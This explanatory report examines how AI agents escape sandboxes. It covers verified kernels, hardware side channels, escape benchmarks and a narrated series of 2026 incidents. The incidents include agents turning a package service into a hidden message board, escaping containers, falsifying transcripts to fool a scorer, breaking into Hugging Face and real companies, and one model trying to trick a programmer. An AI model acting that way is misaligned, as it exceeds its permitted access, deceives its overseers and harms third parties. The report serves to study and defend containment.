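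Those 6.5 million lines rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, roughly three times the length of the C code in the original seL4 proof. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make a valid proof worthless. A proof checker can detect a faulty proof, but it will accept a valid one even if the specification omits a necessary prohibition. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. Their company sells help with this, but the Signal figures support their argument.

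In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li, Gu and colleagues (2021) had already reorganized KVM for Arm processors around a small trusted core and proved that this version keeps each virtual machine's data confidential and intact, even on a multicore machine. The proof does not cover the standard KVM in which researchers found the 2026 escapes, and it still assumes an idealized processor.

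### When the processor breaks the rules

The Spectre attacks, which researchers made public in January 2018, undermined an assumption behind nearly every software boundary. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. But those instructions may already have left traces of secret data in the cache, and a hostile program can sometimes recover the data by measuring how long memory reads take.

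The program under attack may contain every necessary check and still leak a secret, because the processor guesses the result of a check and keeps running before the result is available. By the time the processor corrects a wrong guess, the secret has left a trace. A mathematical model that leaves out guessing and caches cannot represent this leak.

Foreshadow, published in August 2018, affected virtual machines more directly. Hypervisors use memory tables to keep customers apart, but many Intel processors could briefly use a table entry marked invalid. A hostile guest could then recover another customer's data if it was in the processor's nearest cache at that moment, even if the hypervisor's table was entirely correct.

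Processor makers and software developers added defenses for years, but researchers kept finding gaps. In September 2025, a team at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that let a guest influence the processor's predictions while the host was running QEMU. It affected several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones. On one AMD model, with QEMU unmodified and on its default settings, the team read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and recovered a disk encryption key in about 13 minutes. Linux's developers responded by clearing the processor's stored predictions at the right moment, which slows common workloads by about 1 percent.

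VMScape is an escape under the definition used here, because the guest gains access to host memory that the boundary should deny. But it leaks only 32 bytes per second, which limits the damage. At that rate, an attacker who has found a typical encryption key could copy it in about a second, while a terabyte of data would take about a thousand years. By contrast, the KVM flaw that Terra Security's researchers used at DigitalOcean gave them 127 gigabytes. For an operator of AI agents, the main danger from a leak as slow as VMScape is therefore that an agent obtains a password or key and uses it to get into another system.

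That makes the leak fairly easy to plan for. An operator can run agents on machines that hold no valuable keys and serve no other customers. For public clouds, Baviskar and colleagues describe schemes that make an attacker's virtual machine less likely to land on the same server as its target. They warn that an attacker who can start many virtual machines may eventually succeed by trying repeatedly.

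Hardware faults can also change data. In 2014, researchers described Rowhammer, an effect in which a program reads its own memory so often that bits flip in neighboring memory it isn't allowed to access. Others later used it to take control of machines. Such a fault would violate seL4's integrity property without contradicting the proof, because the proof assumes that memory keeps what the kernel stored in it.

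### Settings, devices and air gaps

A verified kernel enforces whatever permissions its operator sets, including mistaken ones. A system the size of the helicopter's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to check by hand, so the seL4 developers built a tool that generates them from a simple plan of the components and proves that they match the plan. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some of its configurations.

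This matters for AI because most of it runs on x86 servers with graphics processors. One published list of verified seL4 configurations includes 64-bit Intel processors, but without the hardware features for running virtual machines or for restricting which memory a device can access. An operator would need both to run an agent in a virtual machine with direct use of a graphics processor. Containment would then depend on unverified code in seL4, as well as on the graphics processor and its software.

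The proof also doesn't cover what an agent sends through a permitted channel. If the policy lets an agent send requests to a package service, seL4 will deliver all of them, including any that exploit a flaw in the service.

An air gap removes a machine's network connection, so the machine can communicate with the outside only through people and objects. Attackers have still crossed air gaps. In 2021, the security company ESET studied 17 sets of malware built for this purpose over 15 years and found that all of them used USB drives. Someone carried the drive in, usually without knowing what was on it. Researchers have shown that computers can also leak data through sound or radio emissions, but ESET found no real attack that used these methods.

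An air gap is therefore a strong boundary with one permitted channel that is used often. An AI developer could screen or ban USB drives, but people still have to bring in software updates and take out the model's work. ESET could study only the malware that someone had found, and could not count the air gaps that held.

### What a record without escapes can show

Where no proof exists, the usual argument for a boundary is that nobody has broken it. Suppose testers make *n* attempts to escape, each with the same chance *r* of success, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

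*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If *n* independent escape attempts all fail, testers can calculate an upper bound on the escape rate. At any higher rate, they would have seen at least one escape more than 95 percent of the time. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand failed attempts give a bound of 0.3 percent, a hundred give 3 percent, ten give 26 percent, and one gives 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing.

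The helicopter flight was arguably a single trial in this sense. Its result alone is compatible with a design that similar teams would break nine times out of ten. DARPA's team evidently believed the true rate was far lower. There are good reasons to believe that, but they come from the proof and the design rather than from the flight.

Even a long record without escapes is compatible with a high chance of one over the same number of future attempts. If *r* equals 3/*n*, the next *n* attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one escape. To lower the upper bound on the risk of any escape in use to 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failed attempts for every attempt they expect in use. A company that planned 10,000 agent runs, and treated each as an escape attempt, would need about three million failed attempts in testing.

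The trials also have to be comparable and independent, and they rarely are. Firecracker's trillions of ordinary requests don't count as trials because they aren't escape attempts. A thousand runs of one AI model are closer to one attacker trying a thousand times than to a thousand different attackers, since every run may miss the same flaw. KVM's shadow tables went almost sixteen years without a published escape before a researcher found two flaws in them within a few months.

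A boundary's record is weaker evidence still when the boundary or the attacker changes. Firecracker 1.13 introduced the April flaw, so no test of an earlier version could have revealed it. A more capable model is a new attacker, and its developers can't assume that the previous model's failed escape attempts show how likely the new one is to succeed.

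## How well do AI models escape sandboxes in tests?

In tests published in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview broke out of containers with 18 different known weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine through previously unreported flaws, but failed to escape Firecracker. The testers had told both models to break out, so these tests measure ability and are poor evidence of how often a model would try to escape on its own.

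### Eighteen containers with known weaknesses

The main public test of container escape is SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only six papers on escape and related tests, and some of those measure something else, such as whether a model will run code known to be risky.

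Each of the 18 tasks puts an agent in a container with a planted weakness. Four involve Kubernetes, eight the container runtime or its settings, and six the kernel. The weaknesses include privileged mode, Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and two of the runc flaws described earlier. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, and two other experts gave broadly similar ratings.

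The agent gets a command line, and in most tasks it has root inside the container. It is told that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which weakness to look for. It can reach the internet but has no search tool. Nobody monitors the container for intrusions, so the agent doesn't have to avoid detection, as a real attacker often would.

The researchers also had to contain any agent that escaped, so they ran each container inside a virtual machine that served as the host, and put the secret file on that machine. An agent that escapes the container can read the file but is still inside the virtual machine, a second sandbox with no known flaws.

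While the researchers were developing the tasks, models found four unintended routes to the secret. Two used default login details that came with the virtual machine software, and two used a kernel flaw other than the planted one. The researchers closed all four. An ordinary company's sandbox probably contains similar mistakes, since even specialists building a sandbox to study escapes overlooked a default login.

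### The first round

The first round covered nine models, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. (A token is a short piece of text, often a single word.) GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download and run, in 16 percent.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped in every scored run of the six easiest tasks. Most of these tasks involve insecure settings like those described earlier. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* points out that such settings arise easily in developers' tools and hastily built test systems.

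At difficulty 3, both models succeeded in about 40 percent of runs, but their successes were all on the same three tasks. Each model solved those three in 14 of 15 runs and failed every run of the other four. If every attempt had had a 40 percent chance of success, five attempts at any task would have produced at least one escape about 92 percent of the time. A container with one of the first three weaknesses would almost certainly have failed on the first attempt, while a few more attempts of the same length at the other four might also have failed.

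Marchand and colleagues write that no model in this round succeeded at difficulty 4 or 5, but their full results list two successes for Opus 4.5 at difficulty 5. Both were on a kernel task where Opus 4.5 had at one point used Dirty COW instead of the planted flaw. That may be why the researchers left them out of the text, though they do not explain the difference.

The researchers also give more than one overall figure for Opus 4.5. It retrieved the secret 44 times, which is 49 percent of the 90 planned runs, or 52 percent of the 84 that appear to have produced a score. A later passage gives 56 percent. The researchers probably switched measures there, since 56 percent matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18), and they compare it with the same measure for Mythos Preview.

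The failures at difficulty 4 are weak evidence of safety. GPT-5 had only ten runs at that level, and by the formula in the previous section, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent.

Some low scores also reflect models refusing or giving up. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27 percent of runs, although it is newer than GPT-5. It refused four of the 18 tasks in its first response and gave up before using its whole budget in 92 percent of its failed runs. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. GPT-5.2's score is therefore a poor guide to what it could do if a user or hostile text in a web page got it to continue.

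The researchers tried to separate finding a weakness from exploiting it by telling GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. Opus 4.5 could apparently exploit some weaknesses that it had failed to find. An operator should not count on a model failing to find a weakness, because newer models are better at finding them and an agent can sometimes look up a published one.

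### Claude Mythos Preview

Soon after publishing their results, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times the earlier limit. The table gives the share of scored runs that ended in an escape:

| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
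| 2 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 41% | 41% | 66% | 69% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 0% | 14% | 47% | 33% | 87% |
| All | 18 | 49% | 52% | 64% | 66% | 84% |
| Token limit | | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |

Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

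Part of the improvement comes from the larger token budget. In the first round, each doubling of the budget raised the average success rate by roughly the same amount, so the older models would probably have scored higher with 100 million tokens. But the newer models all had the same limit, and Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than the next best, GPT-5.4 Pro.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent crashed the sandbox while attempting an exploit. Crashes also ended about half to two-thirds of the other new models' failed runs. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in practice it would stop the agent and attract attention. That is reasonable, but the 84 percent may therefore understate how often Mythos Preview could have built a working exploit. Crashes help a defender only if someone investigates them. If the operator's system automatically restarts a broken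 container and lets the agent continue, the agent gets another attempt.

The experts' difficulty ratings predicted models' performance poorly. Mythos Preview did far better at difficulty 5 than on the two difficulty 4 tasks, which both involve Kubernetes and a second program on the host. One of the two additional experts had rated both of those tasks only 3.

Every weakness in the benchmark was public, and some were up to a decade old, so the models' training data probably covered many of them. The results are strong evidence that a container with a careless setting or an old kernel will not hold a capable agent. None of the tasks includes a fully patched container with tight settings, so the results don't show how secure one would be.

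### An ordinary virtual machine

In August 2026, Dinaburg, of the security firm Trail of Bits, tested a sandbox with no planted flaws. It was the sort of QEMU and KVM virtual machine Dinaburg would normally use for sandboxing, running on a personal Linux computer. GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, had to read a secret file outside the virtual machine.

After about an hour, the agent's exploit crashed the host instead of retrieving the file. The agent had written the exploit itself for Januscape, the KVM flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. Dinaburg counts this as the first of three escapes, though strictly it was a crash, and is confident that the agent would have got the exploit working.

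Dinaburg then installed the latest updates for Debian 12, an older release of a popular Linux distribution. This time the agent escaped by combining two flaws in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. The library's developers had already fixed both flaws, but neither fix had reached Debian 12, and one of the flaws had no CVE number.

For the third attempt, Dinaburg built the newest versions of QEMU and libslirp and removed features the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours, abandoned several approaches and escaped again. It combined three zero-days, in QEMU, KVM and libslirp, with a KVM flaw that the developers had fixed but Debian had not.

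This is one test on one machine, and the set-up helped the agent. Dinaburg started the agent on the host and gave it a login to the virtual machine, because a crash might otherwise have cut it off. An agent inside the virtual machine might have had to guess which software the host was running. Whenever the host froze, it would also have been interrupted and might have lost its work. In this test, Dinaburg restarted the computer by hand and let the agent continue.

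Debian 12's slow updates left unfixed both flaws used in the second attempt and one of the four used in the third. The very latest kernel would have blocked that particular combination, though the agent might have found a replacement. Dinaburg had also turned off the processor protections against attacks like Spectre. This had limited effect on the result, because the agent tried such an attack to read the host's memory, found it too unreliable and used software flaws instead.

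Other restrictions did block some attacks. The agent found a way to attack the host's print server, but AppArmor stopped the server from accessing the files the agent needed. The agent also found a QEMU graphics flaw, but couldn't use it because the virtual machine had no display. These restrictions slowed the agent and closed off some potential routes, but it had enough others.

Dinaburg also tested the agent against Firecracker. The agent did not escape, but it froze the machine by using Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed in newer versions. On a shared server, the freeze would have stopped every other customer's work. The failure to escape fits Firecracker's smaller attack surface, but it is a single failure, and Dinaburg thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time.

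### From a known kernel flaw to a working attack

A container's safety depends partly on how many kernel flaws an agent can exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 898 real flaws that developers had since fixed, including 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an attack from them. In the kernel tasks, the agent starts inside a restricted process and has to gain control of the kernel to read a secret.

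With common defenses switched off, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 of the 193 kernel flaws, or 11 percent, and Mythos Preview on 12, or 6 percent. No other model succeeded on more than one. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with two defenses switched on, which randomized the kernel's location in memory and stopped ordinary programs from creating user namespaces. GPT-5.5's total fell to eight and Mythos Preview's to three.

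These results are very different from those on SandboxEscapeBench, where Mythos Preview succeeded in 87 percent of its runs on the six kernel tasks. The likely reason is the choice of flaws. SandboxEscapeBench uses well-known flaws with published exploits. Wang and colleagues include many flaws with no known exploit, some of which may be impossible to exploit, and they don't count attacks that copy a public exploit. Mythos Preview also had five attempts per task and a very large token budget in SandboxEscapeBench, compared with a single two-hour attempt here.

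The two-hour limit probably makes the results understate what some models can do. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still producing new exploits near the end, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

The main scores also leave out successful attacks that used the wrong flaw. Across all 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 210 times but used the intended flaw in only 120. In the other 90, it exploited something else, often a nearby error that was easier to exploit. The distinction matters for a controlled comparison of models, but for an operator the sandbox has failed in both cases.

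Scores have risen since the original study, in which the best model, Mythos Preview, had 157 successes, or 17 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces the model the company released in September 2026, reports scores of 42.4 percent for Astra, 30.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These totals combine kernel flaws with flaws in V8 and ordinary programs, so they do not show how much better the models have become at attacking the kernel.

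Evidence suggests that familiarity with old flaws raises such scores. ExploitBench, a separate benchmark, uses 41 past flaws in V8, with V8's own memory sandbox switched on. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 process with 21 of the flaws, while no other model they ran did so with any. By September, Astra had scored 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 percent. OpenAI then made a similar test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, and Astra's score fell to 39 percent and Sol's to 5.5 percent.

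Such large drops suggest that the models had learned a good deal about the older flaws, or about closely related attacks, though the newer flaws may just be harder to exploit. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to how a model would do against a newly announced flaw. Controlling V8 is also only part of a browser escape.

### Finding new flaws in hardened software

The harder test is to give a model up-to-date software with its defenses on and no hint that a flaw exists. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe doing this at Anthropic in the weeks before the model's announcement. They report that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major browser and operating system. One browser attack combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

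In nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux kernel flaws to give an ordinary user root access. It also tried to attack the kernel over the network but produced no working exploit in several thousand scans, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defenses. By October, however, Anthropic had a working network attack on the kernel.

Mythos Preview came closest to escaping a virtual machine when it found a flaw in a product that runs virtual machines and is written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a guest write outside its own memory and into the host process. The model could probably have used it to crash the host, but could not turn it into a working escape. Anthropic did not name the product, but the description fits the Firecracker flaw that Amazon announced the same month and credited to Anthropic. If so, the model may have partly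 succeeded against one of the strongest boundaries in wide use.

These findings are better evidence about real boundaries than a benchmark with planted weaknesses, because the flaws were new and the defenses were on. But Anthropic chose which successes to describe, and most of the flaws were still secret because nobody had fixed them. Anthropic also did not publish the number of attempts on each target, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

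OpenAI has since reported similar results for Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). It says the model found new flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to root. Experts led these assessments, and OpenAI doesn't specify how much help they gave or how many attempts failed.

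The security firm Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that used real software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, or 38 percent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the targets were not sandboxes, so the 38 percent isn't an escape rate. In one case, Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox.

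Astra solved none of the challenges in Irregular's top category, "Elite", and the firm saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". That seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser. The two companies may have tested different products, defined "hardened" differently or used different amounts of expert help, but neither published enough detail to tell. The safest reading is that Astra can sometimes escape a well-defended sandbox, but not reliably.

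### What an attempt costs

Runs in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench often cost about a dollar. Runs in the second round could use forty times as many tokens, so the longest probably cost tens of dollars or more.

A better measure is the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. GPT-5.5's 898 attempts on ExploitGym cost an average of $34.55 each, or about $31,000 in total. It succeeded 120 times, so each success cost roughly $260. If kernel attempts cost the same on average, each kernel success would cost about $300 at GPT-5.5's 11 percent success rate with defenses off, and more than $800 at its 4 percent rate with defenses on.

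Searching for new flaws is more expensive. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws. The most serious had been there for 27 years and could crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

When an agent tries to escape a company's sandbox, its operator pays these costs, and the attempt may look like ordinary work on an invoice. A strict limit on tokens or time would make long attempts harder, but it would do little to protect a misconfigured sandbox, since most successful runs in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench took fewer than 25 messages.

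### Will a model try to escape?

In normal use, nobody tells an agent to break out, so the risk also depends on how often it tries anyway.

OpenAI built a test of this inclination after its agents left their sandbox during an ExploitGym run. It gave models the hardest or impossible tasks from that benchmark and placed tempting targets in the surrounding system. The models had no permission to attack these targets. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56 percent of tests. When it later announced Astra, OpenAI gave Sol's rate as 48 percent without explaining the change. Astra did not go after the targets in any of the tests.

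GPT-5.6 Sol's result matters because nobody had told the model to attack those targets. But its task involved writing exploits, so a model doing office work would probably attempt such attacks less often. Astra is more capable than Sol but behaved better, which suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more inclined to attempt them.

Despite Astra's clean record, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra controls that reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it.

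Safety filters can also stop a model that would otherwise try to build an exploit. When Wang and colleagues switched on OpenAI's usual filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit under the standard instructions, and 88 percent of attempts ended before the agent used any tools. These filters run on the AI company's servers, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

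The earlier model can also include an agent's inclination to escape. If *t* is the chance that an agent tries to escape during one run, the chance that the run ends in an escape is *t* × *q* × *p*, where *q* is again the chance of a reachable flaw and *p* the chance that an attempt on it succeeds. If an agent tries in only one run out of a thousand, and its container has a flaw it can exploit half the time, the chance of at least one escape over 10,000 runs is about 99 percent.

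Ruling out even that level of inclination would take about 3,000 tests without an attempt. By the formula in the previous section, that many would show with 95 percent confidence that *t* is below one in a thousand, provided the tests resembled the agent's real work.

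## Which boundaries failed when AI models left their sandboxes?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Some of the agents escaped their containers, but network controls blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet. They reached it through a package service OpenAI had given them for installing software. In several other cases that year, a model used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake.

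### OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI ran the agents in containers inside virtual machines and separately controlled what they could reach over the network. Agents often need to install software, but OpenAI didn't want them to contact public package sites directly. It therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, to download packages from the internet and pass them on. The network controls let agents connect to Artifactory, and many agents shared one login for it.

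The agents behind the attack were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-building test described earlier. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigated for the evaluation group METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts.

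### Warnings from May to July

On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible. The agent tried to get the Artifactory server to fetch the files for it, an attack called server-side request forgery, but the attempt failed.

Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory, the package service, asking other agents to upload it. From May 13, agents working on separate tasks found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. The shared login let them write files, so they didn't need a software flaw to do this.

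On May 26, agents reached the internet using the kind of attack that had failed on May 8. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access, but training and testing continued.

On June 26, agents became administrators of Artifactory by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed logins. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call responders advised that the run could continue.

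The response became stronger only after the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. Responders found that the agents had administrator control, so they took the service offline, removed the shared login and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

The rebuilt Artifactory came online early on July 6, and less than two days later, just after midnight on July 8, an agent used it to reach a public website. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but agents could still reach Artifactory and Artifactory could still reach the internet, so any of the service's several other flaws might offer a new way out. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents, notes that JFrog's later release fixed eight numbered flaws whose discovery was credited to OpenAI's staff.

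### How the agents got out

On July 9, an agent gained root on the virtual machine that ran its container, and a second agent did the same that night. OpenAI has not said what kind of flaw the agents used. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got around them by exploiting Artifactory.

The agents probably didn't need to escape their containers to reach the internet, since other agents had already reached it through Artifactory the day before. The network controls blocked the one direct attempt that OpenAI describes. But they had to allow traffic to Artifactory, so containment also depended on Artifactory being secure.

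OpenAI reports no escape from a hypervisor. An agent with root on a virtual machine can try flaws like the KVM ones described earlier, but these agents had an easier route. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the hypervisor would have contained them.

Some agents left their containers to falsify their own records. They replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently small tests. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their work, but such records could also mislead an operator investigating an escape.

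### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that someone had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed files. At first the agents could only read the servers' settings and passwords, but by the afternoon they were running commands on the servers.

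The servers ran in containers managed by Kubernetes. From one of these, an agent used its permissions to enter a container with privileges over the host machine, and so gained root on that machine. OpenAI mentions no kernel flaw at this step, so the container boundary probably failed because of its settings. Within 13 hours of first running a command, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By July 13 they had run code in 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories. They had also taken login details for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts and messaging system.

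On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. The company did not yet know whose system it was, and had found no sign that the attacker had altered the public models and datasets on its platform.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. It discovered its own role in the attack only because agents were also attacking its infrastructure. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests linked to Artifactory's accounts. About four hours later, agents escaped the container that held Artifactory itself. The patch gap caused this failure, because the agents adapted a published exploit for an already public flaw in the machine's kernel.

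The agents also read 956 stored passwords and keys that day, including some for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20, they found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had stolen them. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, eight weeks after its agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet.

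Meanwhile, a different model had found the first agents' code and stolen key material in Artifactory's storage and used them to gain administrator access again. An operator who stops an escaped agent therefore also has to find anything it left where other agents can read it.

### What held

The agents ran much of the attack from Modal, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without a password. Agents used it to gain root inside that customer's container, which gave them a base with an internet connection. According to OpenAI, Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way."

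Modal's container is the clearest case of a boundary that held during the attack, but the evidence is limited. Modal was judging its own product, and the agents may never have tried to break out. They could already run code in the container and connect to other machines, which was what they needed.

Some of Hugging Face's permissions also worked. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent stole a server's login, but the system refused its requests for stored secrets. This limited what the agent could do with that login but did not stop the attack, because other agents got such secrets by different routes.

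### Other models that left their sandboxes

In an early case from 2024, described in OpenAI's system card for its model o1, the target of a hacking exercise failed to start because of a bug. The model looked around the network and found that someone had left Docker's control interface open on the host. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target and obtain the secret it was meant to find. OpenAI considered the behavior harmless but noted that the model had gained extra access when its goal proved impossible.

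In March 2026, developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency. ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that the model did this on its own initiative. The report mentions no software flaw, so the sandbox probably allowed outgoing connections that it should have blocked.

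Claude Mythos Preview's escape, which Anthropic disclosed in April, is a different kind of evidence because the model was told to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model used a "moderately sophisticated" exploit to reach the internet, then messaged a researcher. The model also published details of its escape online, which seems to have gone beyond its instructions.

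After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that in six of them, which it grouped into three incidents, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests took place in an environment run by Irregular. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

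In four of the runs, the test's fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It recognized that the system was real but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it before the site removed it about an hour later. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

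OpenAI, Meta and Google later confirmed incidents from tests at Irregular. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" that gave its model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May by guessing passwords or using ones it found publicly. Google said the model stopped each time it realized the company was real, according to Willison.

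Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, also left a test environment that summer. The research firm Frontier Security disclosed the case, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* reports that the sandbox had not been set up properly.

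An unreleased OpenAI model built to work for hours or days spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post code on GitHub. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on asked for submissions through GitHub. The Next Web's *OpenAI's maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that earlier models had given up at this point.

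On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up the network addresses of websites (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours (Forkast, 2026, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*).

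The table classifies these cases by the four kinds of failure defined at the start. It gives the date of each event if that is public, and otherwise the date the event was reported.

| Case | Date | How the model got out | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 2024 | Open control interface for Docker | Misconfiguration |
| Alibaba's agent | March 2026 | Outgoing connection | Probably a permitted channel |
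| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Exploit, details not public | Flaw, in the boundary or a permitted channel |
| Claude models at Irregular | From April 2026 | Open internet connection | Misconfiguration |
| Google's Gemini at Irregular | May 2026 | Probably the same | Probably misconfiguration |
| OpenAI's agents, before attacking Hugging Face | July 2026 | Zero-days in the package service | Permitted channel |
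| OpenAI's agents, inside its own systems | July 19, 2026 | Known kernel flaw | Flaw in the boundary |
| OpenAI's long-running model | July 2026 | Flaw in the sandbox | Probably a flaw in the boundary |
| Meta's model at Irregular | August 2026 | Open internet connection | Misconfiguration |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | Badly configured sandbox | Misconfiguration |
| OpenAI's search agent | September 20, 2026 | Address lookup service | Permitted channel |

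No public case involved a hardware leak, probably because these models had easier ways out.

The UK AI Security Institute's incident in late July does not belong in the table because no boundary failed. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes, so no boundary separated them from the people they targeted. The institute's testers found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the internet across 122 test attempts. In the worst one, Mythos 5 tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code.

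### Were they all misconfigurations?

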